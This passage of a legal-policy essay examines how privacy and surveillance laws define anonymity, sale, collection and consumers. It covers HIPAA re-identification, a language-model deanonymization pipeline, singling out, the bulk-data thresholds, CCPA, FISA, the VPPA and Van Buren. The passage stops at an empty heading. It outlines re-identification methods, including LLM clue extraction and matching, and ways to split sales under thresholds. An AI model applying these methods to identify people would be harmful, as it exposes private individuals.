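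Some arithmetic shows why these limits work well for simple tables. Suppose an area has 20,000 residents spread evenly over 80 birth years and two sexes. Each combination of birth year and sex then matches 20,000 ÷ 160 = 125 people. With the exact date of birth, the average falls to 125 ÷ 365, or about a third of a person, so most combinations that occur would match only one resident. In 2000 Latanya Sweeney estimated that full postcode, sex and date of birth distinguished 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later estimated 63%.

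If the record also includes something rare, such as a diagnosis that affects one person in 1,000, the expected number of matches falls from 125 to about 0.125. The list does not require hospitals to remove diagnoses, since medical records would be useless for research without them.

Two parts of the Safe Harbor are closer to standards. The last item on the list covers any other "unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", and the hospital must have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. Under official guidance from 2012, "actual knowledge" has a narrow meaning, so a hospital that has only read studies about re-identification does not have actual knowledge that its own data is identifiable.

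A hospital can instead use an expert with suitable statistical training. The expert must determine that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying someone, given other reasonably available information, is "very small", and must document the analysis. The regulation gives no number for "very small". The expert can allow exact dates if the recipient works under tight controls, or require the hospital to remove rare diagnoses that the list would let it keep. But this option costs money, and the hospital can choose its own expert.

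Measured rates of re-identification vary widely with the data and the attacker's knowledge. Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky matched 15,000 hospital records that met the Safe Harbor standard with a commercial database and correctly identified two people, or 0.013%. In 2011, Khaled El Emam and colleagues reviewed 14 published attacks and found an average success rate of 34% for health data, but many of the attacks were small, and few targeted data that met existing standards. Sweeney and colleagues later correctly named about a quarter of the people they tried to identify in Safe Harbor data from a Californian study of household pollution. That study recorded details of people's homes that also appear in public property records.

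These results are consistent with each other, because the list worked well when the remaining columns had no close match elsewhere and badly when they did. The list covers only what is in the hospital's file, regardless of what other people have published.

### Language models that match writing to people

The list of 18 items dates from 2000, and researchers have since found ways to identify people from details it doesn't mention, such as genetic sequences. In 2013, a team led by Yaniv Erlich used genealogy websites to infer surnames from anonymous genomes and identified nearly 50 people.

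Language models have made it much cheaper to identify people from ordinary writing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to link pseudonymous accounts that belonged to the same person. One test matched accounts on the technology forum Hacker News with LinkedIn profiles, after the researchers had removed the direct links between them. A language model first extracted clues from each person's writing, such as a job, a city or a hobby. The system converted these clues into numerical representations and searched for the most similar profiles. A model then compared the best candidates and either chose one or gave no answer.

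At best, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of its answers were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at the same level of accuracy. If 1,000 people had a matching profile, the system would make about 680 correct identifications and 76 wrong ones. It works on unstructured text, whereas earlier attacks usually needed structured data, such as film ratings with dates, or an investigator willing to spend hours on one person.

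The researchers tested online posts, not medical records, and patients rarely publish a second copy of their hospital notes, but the notes contain the same kinds of clue. Jiang and colleagues at New York University (2026) trained language models on clinical notes stripped of the Safe Harbor identifiers and found that the models could still infer facts such as a patient's sex and neighbourhood. A note about a retired ferry captain who fell from the stage at a daughter's wedding might contain none of the first 17 identifiers. It is debatable whether those details would count as a "unique identifying characteristic", and a hospital that scans its notes for names and numbers would probably miss them.

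Congress or the health department could add free text to the list, but hospitals would then lose many of the records that medical research needs. The GDPR's standard doesn't need amending, because when identifying a writer takes a few model queries instead of several hours' work, more means become "reasonably likely to be used" and more data becomes personal. However, a company that lawfully published a dataset as anonymous in 2019 can't retrieve the copies if the data later becomes personal. The standard also gives a small clinic less certainty than a list that an employee can check in an afternoon.

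### Isolating exactly one row

Recital 26 lists "singling out" as one means of identification but doesn't define it. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim tried to define it in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2020). In their model, an attacker sees what a company has published about a dataset and writes a condition, such as "born on 15 March and owns a dog". The condition isolates a person if exactly one row of the dataset meets it. An intuitive standard would call the publication safe if no attacker can isolate anyone.

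That definition fails because an attacker can isolate someone without seeing any data. Suppose a dataset contains n people drawn at random from a population, and a share w of the population meets the condition. The chance that exactly one row meets it is

n × w × (1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹.

The last factor is the chance that none of the other n − 1 people meet the condition. The formula multiplies by n because any of the n people could be the one who does. With 365 people and the condition "born on 15 March", w is about 1/365, so n × w equals 1 and the chance that exactly one person matches is (364/365)³⁶⁴, or about 37%. For large datasets, a condition that matches one person in n gives a chance close to 1/e, or 36.8%. The attacker has learned nothing about anybody, yet every publication, even a blank page, would fail the simple definition.

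Cohen and Nissim repaired the definition by counting only conditions that are very unlikely to match anyone by chance. If a condition matches one person in a billion, the chance that it isolates someone among 365 people is only about one in 2.7 million. An attacker who regularly isolates people with such conditions must be getting information from the publication. Formally, w, the probability that the condition matches a random person, must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n, the number of people in the dataset. A method of publishing data is secure if every attacker's chance of isolating a row with a condition that rare is also negligible.

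They then tested k-anonymity, a common technique that blurs records until each one looks the same as at least k − 1 others. With k = 10, a publication might contain ten identical rows for people who share a combination of blurred details so long that perhaps only one person in a trillion would fit it. The attacker adds an unrelated condition that about one person in ten meets, such as a phone number ending in 7. The chance that exactly one of the ten people meets it is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The attacker could not have done this by luck without the published rows, because the combined condition matches only about one person in ten trillion.

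In 2014, the European data protection authorities' working party said that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out. Cohen and Nissim conclude that it does not. They also prove that differential privacy, which adds calculated random noise to published results, meets their definition, although the working party had been less confident about it.

The proof assumes that the rows are independent draws from a population, which is false for a table of families. A regulator might reasonably object that a condition about the last digit of a phone number would not help anyone find the person. Cohen and Nissim present their definition as a minimum, so a method that meets it may still fail to make data legally anonymous. But their work gives lawyers a claim about a technique that a mathematician can refute, which the recital does not.

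### Sensitive data and the size of a circle

Many laws give extra protection to sensitive personal data, and companies have the same incentive to stay outside that category. The GDPR forbids organisations to process data that reveals, for example, someone's health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that this includes data from which someone could infer such facts, so a company can no longer avoid the rule by arguing that it never recorded the facts themselves. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials to declare their interests publicly. Publishing the name of an official's partner counted as processing sensitive data because the name could reveal the official's sexual orientation.

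The ruling closes a loophole but leaves the category without a clear boundary. The map provider's records show visits to clinics, mosques and gay bars, as well as millions of trips to the supermarket. If every record from which someone might infer something sensitive needs extra protection, the provider may have to extend that protection to the whole database. That might be right for location data, but the same reasoning could cover a list of people's lunch orders.

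American laws tend to give location a numerical boundary instead. Maryland treats a location as sensitive if it places someone within a radius of 1,750 feet, and California uses 1,850 feet. A provider that blurred every position to a circle with a radius of 1,800 feet would escape Maryland's definition but fall within California's. That circle covers about 0.95 square kilometres, so it would contain about 9,500 residents in a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, but about two in countryside with two people per square kilometre.

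### Counting the people in a transfer

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk data, in force since April 2025, sets thresholds based on the number of people whose data is involved. It restricts transactions that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or companies and people tied to them, access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. Above the thresholds, it bans data brokerage and allows some other deals, such as employment and vendor contracts, only with security measures.

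| Type of data | Transfer counts as bulk above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other biological profiles, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

If a transfer mixes several types of data, the lowest relevant threshold applies. The rule also covers data that a company has anonymised, pseudonymised or encrypted, so a seller cannot avoid it by replacing names with codes. This makes sense for a rule aimed at foreign governments, because an intelligence service may hold other files to match the data against and can put far more effort into identifying people than an ordinary buyer can.

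A threshold gives people a reason to split a transfer into smaller ones, so the rule adds up all transactions between the same American seller and the same foreign buyer over the preceding 12 months. Suppose an American broker has location data from 3,600 phones and wants to sell it to buyers in China.

| How the broker splits the sale | Highest 12-month total for one buyer | Over the threshold? |
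|---|---|---|
| All 3,600 phones to one buyer | 3,600 | Yes |
| 900 different phones each quarter to one buyer | 3,600 | Yes, from the second sale, when the total reaches 1,800 |
| 900 phones to each of four buyers | 900 | No |
| 900 different phones to one buyer every 13 months | 900 | No |

The broker could also sell one buyer the movements of the same 900 phones every week for a year. On a natural reading, the total would stay at 900 devices, although a year of someone's movements reveals much more than a day's.

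A separate clause prohibits any transaction that "has the purpose of evading or avoiding" the rule. The clause would probably apply if the four buyers were sister companies that planned to recombine the data, or if the broker's emails discussed how to stay below 1,000. It would be much harder to apply if four unrelated retailers had each asked for data about a different city. Chinese buyers would still have data on the same 3,600 phones, but the sales would be lawful unless the government could prove that the broker intended to evade the rule.

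The Justice Department's rule sets no minimum for the most dangerous cases, which are location data from a list of sensitive government sites and data that a seller markets as linked to government employees or members of the military. A broker that sold location data from one soldier's phone under that description would break the rule.

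## Defining the act and the actor: selling, collecting, buying and being a consumer

A rule with a sound purpose clause and a broad definition of data can still fail because of the words it uses for the act, the company or the customer. Three American disputes depend on the meaning of such words: "sell" in California's privacy law, "collect" and "target" in the rules for intelligence agencies, and "consumer" in a law about video rentals.

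### Selling without a price

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, in force since January 2020, lets people tell a business not to sell their personal information. The Act defined selling broadly, to include renting, disclosing or transferring the information to another company "for monetary or other valuable consideration". Consideration means whatever one side gives in exchange.

Businesses often pass on advertising data without being paid for it. A shop advertising on Facebook can add Facebook's free tracking code, now called the Meta Pixel, to its website. The code sends Facebook data on which products each visitor looked at. Facebook pays nothing for this data, but the shop can show adverts to the same people and measure how many of them buy something. In December 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook had told advertisers it did not need to change its web tracking,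 because such routine transfers might not count as selling under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The Act also exempted data that a business passed to a "service provider" working on its behalf, which gave advertising companies a second argument.

Sephora, a cosmetics chain, told visitors to its website that it did not sell their personal information. California's attorney general alleged that other companies' code on the site could record what shoppers put in their baskets, including prenatal vitamins, and that Sephora received advertising and analytics services in return. On that theory, the services were valuable consideration, so Sephora was selling the information under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Sephora settled for $1.2 million in August 2022. It complained, correctly, that the Act did not use "sale" in the traditional sense, though the Act's definition had been public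 for four years.

By then Californians had already voted to fix this. Proposition 24, which about 56% of voters approved in November 2020, gave them the right to opt out of "sharing" as well as selling from January 2023. Sharing means passing personal information to a third party, with or without payment, for "cross-context behavioral advertising", which is advertising aimed at people based on what they did on other companies' sites and apps. Regulations under the measure also prevent a company from providing such advertising as a service provider.

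If the map provider in the invented location clause operated in California, the two verbs would cover its conduct unevenly.

| What the provider does with journeys | Selling? | Sharing? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes cash for them from a data broker | Yes | Only if the transfer is for this kind of advertising |
| Lets a social network's free code record them, to target adverts | Yes, on the attorney general's theory | Yes |
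| Gives them to an AI developer and gets nothing back | Probably not | No |
| Uses them to target adverts in its own app | No | No |

Adding "share" could even weaken "sell". A company that gives data to an AI developer in return for a vague future benefit could argue that voters would not have added "share" if "sell" already covered transfers without payment. The attorney general has continued to read "sell" broadly. DoorDash, a food delivery company, paid $375,000 in February 2024 over its membership of a marketing cooperative, in which companies pool their customers' details so that each can advertise to the others' customers. But that case settled too, so no court tested the broad reading.

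The last row of the table favours large companies. A company that runs a map, a video site and an advertising system under a single brand can combine data from all three without passing anything to a third party, whereas a small shop has to send its data elsewhere to get similar adverts. Other limits, such as California's test of compatible purposes, may still apply, but the right to opt out of sharing does not let people stop a company from combining data in this way.

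Since the amendment took effect, enforcement has focused more on whether opt-outs work than on what verbs such as "sell" mean. In February 2026, for example, Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million over allegations that a customer's opt-out often applied only to one device or one streaming service. This is some progress, because a company defending a faulty opt-out has mostly stopped arguing that it doesn't have to offer one.

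### When an agency has collected something

US Defense Department rules from 1982 treated data from electronic sources as "collected" only once somebody had "processed [it] into intelligible form". When signals arrived on tapes that staff had to decode and transcribe, this definition fairly described when an analyst could first learn anything from them. Once storage became cheap, an agency could record millions of messages and, under the same definition, have collected none of them. The department's 2016 manual instead treats information as collected when the agency receives it, whether or not the agency keeps it. The manual still excludes material that an employee views online without copying or using it.

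In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". After Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA was gathering Americans' phone records in bulk, Clapper defended his answer with the older idea of collection. He compared the data to books in a library and said that collection would mean taking one off the shelf and reading it. He later apologised and said instead that the phone records programme had not come to mind. The definition may therefore not have caused his false answer, but it let him defend the answer in a way that sounded respectable.

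The meaning of "target" similarly determines what Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act permits. This provision, added in 2008, lets agencies compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. An agency may not target Americans, or target a foreigner as a pretext for reading a particular American's messages. But when a target in Lisbon exchanges emails with a cousin in Ohio, the agency gets the cousin's messages too. Officials call this incidental collection, and the rules allow it because the cousin was not the target.

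The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a report on the news site anoni.net. If each target wrote to only two Americans, and no American heard from more than one target, the databases would contain messages involving about 700,000 Americans. The FBI can search those messages by an American's name or email address without a warrant. Its statistics show 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The intelligence director's office described the 34% rise from 2024 to 2025 as a slight increase.

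The fall since 2022 is still very large. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) reports that Congress made 56 changes to the programme in 2024, including new limits on the FBI, but that supporters and critics disagree about what the numbers show. Fewer searches mean fewer occasions to read an American's messages, but they don't reduce the number of messages the agencies hold, because the ban on targeting Americans does not limit incidental collection.

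### Buying data instead of demanding it

The rules above govern access that the government compels or obtains by interception, so an agency can avoid most of them by buying the data instead. The Stored Communications Act, for example, makes this possible because its definitions describe the phone and early email companies of 1986, when it was passed.

1. The Act generally forbids a company that provides communications services to the public to give customer records to the government without a court order, a subpoena or similar legal process.
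2. It lets the same company give records, though not the contents of messages, to anyone who is not a government body. Other laws may restrict this, but many apps that record location are not communications providers at all.
3. A data broker that acquires the records does not carry or store messages for the public, so the ban on giving them to the government does not apply to it.
4. An agency buys the records from the broker.

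The law prohibits the direct transfer but permits both steps of the indirect one. The hypothetical company similarly reached a forbidden use of location data through two lawful steps.

The Defense Department's manual makes the purchase easier still by counting as "publicly available" anything the public can get by subscription or purchase. Phone location data on sale therefore falls into the same broad category as a newspaper. A panel of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence criticised this reasoning in a January 2022 report, declassified in June 2023. The panel observed that no government could have ordered billions of people to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones and web advertising had produced much the same result. It found that data on sale could now be as sensitive as what agencies gather by targeted surveillance, and that the agencies did not know enough about what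 they were buying.

The panel recommended that agencies catalogue their purchases and adopt stricter rules for sensitive data, but it did not recommend that they stop buying, because the data has clear intelligence value. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for records of a phone's past movements, but the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the decision as covering purchases. The agency had searched its data on the locations of phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. When Congress considered a ban in 2024, the White House objected that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same information.

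This last argument has weakened now that the Justice Department's bulk data rule restricts sales to six hostile countries. It was never a very good argument against warrants. A foreign spy agency can do serious harm with data on an American's movements, but it cannot arrest that person or deport a relative. The critics' evidence about internal controls is also fairly strong. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had bought phone location data without following its privacy rules, and that one employee had used the data to track colleagues.

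The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have required the government to get a court order for data that it now buys. The House of Representatives passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In November 2026, campaigners were still asking Congress to close the "data broker loophole". The courts may act before Congress does. In summer 2026, the Supreme Court held that police must generally obtain a warrant before seeking location data that Google and other companies collect (Mark, 2026, *Does a video store privacy law apply online?*). An agency could still argue that buying data from a willing seller is different from demanding it. The status of purchased data also became an issue in the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies that year.

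### Section 702 after its expiry

Campaigners want Congress to address data brokers when it renews Section 702. *House Blocks Extension of Section 702 Spying Powers* (Free Press, 2026) reports that 19 House Republicans joined 199 Democrats on 11 June 2026 to block an extension. The provision expired the next day.

Surveillance did not stop when Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until their own expiry dates, and that the surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.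 It could still buy data as before, so the lapse would make purchases relatively more attractive.

Supporters want to renew the programme before the new, Democratic-controlled Congress takes office in January. In November three senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General, asked Congress to restore it and warned that delay would endanger lives. By the government's count, the programme contributes to over 60% of the president's daily briefing (Michigan Public, 2026). The Republican senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants a vote this year because 2027 would bring "a very different 702" (quoted in Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

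More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose adding the renewal of Section 702 to the defence bill at the last stage, without proper debate. They want to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages and to limit purchases of data from brokers. By 18 November negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and anoni.net reported no outcome on 4 December. S. 3893, a bill before the Senate, would require a warrant for these searches. A warrant rule limited to Section 702 databases would not cover data bought from brokers, because the agencies do not obtain that data under Section 702.

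S. 3893 would also narrow the list of companies that must help the agencies. The history of that list shows that outdated definitions can hinder governments too. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that one company, reportedly a data centre operator, was not an "electronic communication service provider" under the Act and so did not have to cooperate. Congress responded in 2024 by adding any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Critics pointed out that those words could cover almost any business with a wifi router. Congress had exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities, but not office landlords or repair shops, so the new definition might include thousands of businesses that nobody had meant to involve.

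### The newsletter subscriber and the video shop

In 1987 a video shop clerk gave a reporter a list of 146 films rented by Judge Robert Bork, President Reagan's nominee to the Supreme Court. Congress responded with the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 (Kunzelman, 2026, *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*). The Act forbids a "video tape service provider" from knowingly disclosing which videos a consumer requested or obtained, unless the consumer consents. A "consumer" includes any "subscriber of goods or services from a video tape service provider".

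Michael Salazar subscribed to a free email newsletter from 247Sports, a sports news site owned by Paramount, and watched videos on the site. He alleges that the Meta Pixel sent Facebook the title of each video and his Facebook ID. The lower courts assumed that Paramount was a provider and that the Video Privacy Protection Act protects this kind of information. The remaining question, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026), is whether "goods or services" means everything a provider offers or only its audiovisual products.

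Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, lists two appeals courts that favor the broad reading, the Second and Seventh Circuits, and two that favor the narrow one, the Sixth and D.C. Circuits.

| Person whose viewing history the company discloses | Consumer on the broad reading? | Consumer on the narrow reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a film | Yes | Yes |
| Subscribes to a newsletter and watches free clips | Yes | No, if the newsletter is not an audiovisual product |
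| Buys a bandanna and watches free clips | Yes | No |
| Watches free clips without buying or signing up for anything | Probably not | No |

Paramount uses the bandanna purchase, which has nothing to do with the videos, to make the broad reading look absurd. But Facebook could receive the same information about all four people, and neither reading protects the last one. In a brief quoted in EPIC's *MediaPost* (2026), the privacy groups on Salazar's side say the Act protects anyone with "a commercial relationship" with a provider. The wording gives them some support. Congress limited the definition of protected information to requests for "specific video materials or services" but left the word "video" out of the definition of a consumer, which suggests the omission was deliberate.

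In 1988 this hardly mattered. A shop knew what people watched because they had rented it, so almost everyone with a viewing history was a consumer on either reading. A website can record what people watch without renting them anything, so someone with a viewing history may no longer be a consumer on both readings. The drafters did plan for new technology in the Act's definition of a provider, which covers anyone who deals in video cassettes "or similar audio visual materials". That phrase is how a law about tapes came to apply to websites.

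At the argument on 14 October 2026, several justices doubted that Congress had meant to go so far. Justice Kavanaugh said, "We are a textualist Court but usually not a literalist Court," a remark that Balls and Strikes' *The Supreme Court’s Right Flank Wants to Give You Fewer Privacy Rights* (2026) quotes critically. Chief Justice Roberts asked whether the Court should first consider the law's general purpose. Justice Kagan found the wording "relatively clear" and told Paramount that it could simply ask for consent or stop selling people's information. Mark thought the justices seemed sceptical of Salazar's claims, but Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, expected Salazar to win. In late November, the Court's docket, *Michael Salazar, Petitioner v. Paramount Global, dba 247Sports* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025), showed no decision.

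Much of the alarm is about the potential damages. Salazar seeks $2,500 for each person affected, so a site with a million newsletter subscribers could face a claim for $2.5 billion over free sports clips. Kavanaugh worried that the broad reading would expose every business with a video on its website to liability. That worry is more about who counts as a provider, which the Court did not agree to decide. If the Court narrows "consumer" to protect businesses that are not really in the video trade, it will also exempt video companies that give their videos away and offer subscriptions only to something else.

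A victory for Salazar might not last long either. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court to Decide if Newsletter Subscribers are VPPA “Consumers”* (2026) notes that courts also disagree about who is a provider and whether data from tracking code identifies a person. In 2025 the Second Circuit, which reads "consumer" broadly, decided that information is protected only if an ordinary person could use it to identify the viewer. Most people could not pick a Facebook ID out of a string of computer code, although Facebook can do so instantly. The test suits a clerk who hands a list to a journalist, but it ignores whether the recipient that matters most online, a company such as Facebook, can identify the viewer.

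### Broader verbs and what they cost

The video law, the 1986 communications law and the Pentagon's 1982 rules all described the technology or trade of their time. Each definition worked at first because the conduct it named and the harm it was meant to prevent nearly always occurred together. California's "sell" is slightly different because free tracking code was already common in 2018, so the law's drafters did not need to predict anything. They used the public's word for the trade, defined it more broadly, and left companies free to rely on the ordinary meaning.

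The GDPR avoids most of these disputes by defining the regulated act broadly. "Processing" means any operation on personal data, including collecting, storing, consulting, disclosing and deleting it. The main actor, the controller, can be in any line of business. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice applied these definitions to Fashion ID, a German clothes shop whose website included Facebook's "Like" button. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they never clicked it. The court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, without having to decide whether it had sold anything or whether the visitors were subscribers.

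A verb as wide as "process" also covers a plumber who keeps a list of customers' addresses, so the law needs permissions and exceptions for ordinary conduct. Companies then look for loopholes in those permissions and exceptions instead. Meta's long dispute over its adverts, for example, was about the legal ground for processing data, not about whether Meta was processing it. An actor can also fall outside the law, because the GDPR does not apply to member states' national security activities. Even in the Fashion ID case, the shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data after receiving it.

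## How courts use purpose and intent to close gaps, and where they cannot

A company can rely on a convenient reading of a data law only until a court rejects it. Most software has no equivalent of a judge. A judge can consider what a word covers, what the legislature wanted and whether somebody arranged the facts to fit the wording, and can then decide an unforeseen case without waiting for an amendment.

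### Two ways to read a doubtful word

Suppose the map provider uses the names of nearby wifi networks to work out where its customers live, and argues in court that network names are not "location data". A judge who favours textual interpretation asks what an ordinary reader would have understood by "location data" when the statute passed. To decide, the judge consults dictionaries, the statute's other uses of the phrase, and canons, which are rules of thumb for reading legal language. If another section lists "location data and network identifiers" as separate things, the provider probably wins. A judge who favours purposive interpretation starts with the problem the statute addressed, which was companies keeping records of people's movements. Network names that reveal a home address cause the same problem, so the provider probably loses.

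The best argument for the textual method is that legislators vote on words. Opposing groups may accept a bill only because of its exact wording, and a judge who goes beyond that wording to serve the bill's purpose may undo their compromise. The best argument for the purposive method is that people looking for loopholes can study the text after the drafters have finished it, so they will always have an advantage if judges never look beyond the words.

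In practice the methods overlap. Textualists read words in context, and the "absurdity doctrine" described by He and colleagues lets American courts disregard a provision when no reasonable person could endorse its result. Purposive judges also consider the words. The choice of method matters most when the words and the purpose both seem clear but conflict.

### One intention among hundreds of legislators

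The purposive method needs a purpose, and a legislature may not have a single one. Suppose 100 legislators vote on the location clause. Forty vote for it believing that "keep it secure" means only blocking intruders, 35 vote for it believing that the phrase also allows fraud scoring, and 25 vote against it. The clause passes 75 to 25, but neither reading has majority support. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that Congress is a "they", not an "it", and called legislative intent an oxymoron.

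Committee reports and speeches help only partly, because a member who lost an argument over the wording can put the losing view on the record and hope that a judge will quote it. The 75 supporters may still have agreed on a more general aim, such as stopping providers from compiling their customers' movements for advertisers. A judge could use that aim to reject "relevant local offers", but not to decide the question of fraud scoring. In 1987 the legal scholar William Eskridge proposed that courts interpret statutes "dynamically", in light of present circumstances. A judge could then decide about fraud scoring without finding an original intention, but would be making policy, and voters cannot remove a federal judge.

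### Nearly every phone record in the country

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI seek a secret court order for business records "relevant to an authorized investigation" into terrorism or foreign spying. The wording suggests a narrow request, such as an agent asking a car rental firm about a suspect. From May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court used the section to order phone companies to give the NSA nearly all their call records every day. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

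The government argued that courts had always read "relevant" broadly, and had sometimes let a grand jury demand many documents to find the few that mattered. It said analysts could trace a suspect's unknown contacts only by searching everyone's records, so everyone's records were relevant. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) explains that an analyst could start from a suspicious number and follow its contacts for three "hops". If every number had 40 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach 40 + 1,600 + 64,000 = 65,640 numbers.

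The board, an independent agency within the executive branch, found that the programme conflicted with the statute in four ways. The records had no link to a specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them. They could count as "relevant" only if the word had no limit. The statute gave no basis for demanding records that did not yet exist, and it let only the FBI obtain records, not the NSA. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Common Dreams (2015) reported that a year later the board still listed its advice to end the programme as "not implemented".

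On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York rejected the government's reading in *ACLU et al v Clapper*. The judges said the statute required records to be relevant to "an authorized investigation", and the government had not tied them to any particular one. Congress had also excluded "threat assessments", which the FBI may open without specific facts, and the judges considered a store of records for possible future searches even further from an investigation. The same court had once ruled that a demand for everything in an accountant's three filing cabinets was too broad. The judges also expected Congress to authorise such a large change openly.

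Most of this reasoning came from the text, so a careful reading can close a loophole as well as open one. Yet the secret court had accepted the same words about every 90 days for almost nine years. The appeals court suggested that it might have ruled differently partly because it heard both sides, while normally only government lawyers appeared before the secret court. Former judges of the secret court had told the board that hearing opposing arguments would greatly improve the court's decisions on new surveillance programmes.

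The government also argued that Congress had approved its reading by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The appeals court disagreed because few members knew what they were renewing. Members could study a classified briefing paper only in secure rooms, without their staff, and in 2011 the House intelligence committee didn't share the paper with other members.

| Date | Event | Time since the first order |
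|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2006 | The secret court first approves the collection | |
| 5 June 2013 | The Guardian reveals it, using Edward Snowden's documents | 7 years |
| 29 August 2013 | The secret court first issues an opinion that explains its approval | 7 years 3 months |
| 7 May 2015 | The appeals court rejects the reading | 8 years 11 months |
| 2 June 2015 | Congress replaces the wording | 9 years |
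| 29 November 2015 | Bulk collection ends | 9 years 6 months |

Congress patched the law nine years after the loophole was first used, but less than two years after the public learned of it. The appeals court had left the programme running because Congress was already debating a replacement. The new law, the USA Freedom Act, required each request to use a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a device. It also required the secret court to appoint an outside lawyer in cases that raise new legal questions, unless the court finds this inappropriate.

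The patch stopped the collection of everyone's records, but the NSA could still follow each target's contacts for two hops. As a result, it obtained 534 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, from orders that covered 40 targets, or more than 13 million records per target. The agency shut the programme down in 2019.

### The police sergeant and the gate

In the phone records case, the appeals court held the government to the limits in the statute. Six years later, the Supreme Court refused to read a purpose limit into a criminal law.

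Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had permission to search a database of licence plates "only for law enforcement purposes". A man secretly working with the authorities offered him money to find out whether the owner of a certain plate was an undercover officer, and Van Buren ran the search. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Act punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access", which it defines as using permitted access to obtain information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain".

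In June 2021 the Supreme Court voted six to three to reverse the conviction. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the argument was largely about the word "so". The government took "entitled so" to mean entitled in those circumstances, and Van Buren was not entitled to run a search for money. The majority took "so" to refer to the method already mentioned, using a computer that the person may access. Under this test, which the majority called "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", someone who may open Folder Y doesn't commit this crime by opening it for a forbidden reason, but someone who gets into Folder X, which is off limits, does.

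Justice Thomas's dissent relied on property law, under which a person allowed to enter land for one purpose trespasses by entering for another. Most people would similarly say that a parking attendant who may drive a car to the garage exceeds his permission by taking it to the beach. Purpose limitation in data law rests on a similar idea, so the majority needed good reasons to reject that idea here.

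The Court rejected the government's reading partly because it would have made so many people criminals. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* quotes the majority's warning about "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens" who break computer-use policies. The reading was also arbitrary, because guilt could depend on whether an employer had worded its policy as a limit on "use" or on "access". A gate is also easier for courts to check. Ohm, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, observes that under a purpose test, liability depended on what a person was thinking while clicking a mouse. With a gate, a court can usually establish from a system's settings whether an account could open a file, without reconstructing a motive.

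This test leaves a gap for dishonest insiders. An employee who is allowed to open billing records doesn't commit this crime by copying them to sell to a competitor. Laws on trade secrets, fraud and health records cover some such cases, but the Congressional Research Service warned that they might not cover all of them. The police department also couldn't easily build a gate that blocks only searches made for bad purposes. It could make officers enter a case number before each search, but a corrupt officer could enter a false one.

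The majority also left open whether a written ban can close a gate. Under one reading, an employee who breaks a business-use-only rule by playing solitaire commits no crime, but one who opens a "games" folder that the employer has declared off limits might. Ohm expects courts to give little weight to restrictions buried in a website's terms, but argues that a letter ordering a particular user to stop should count as much as a password. Such a letter gives clear notice, but treating it like a password would let a company threaten a journalist with prosecution for studying its public website just by sending a letter. This worries many of the scholars who disagree with Ohm.

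### Rules against avoidance

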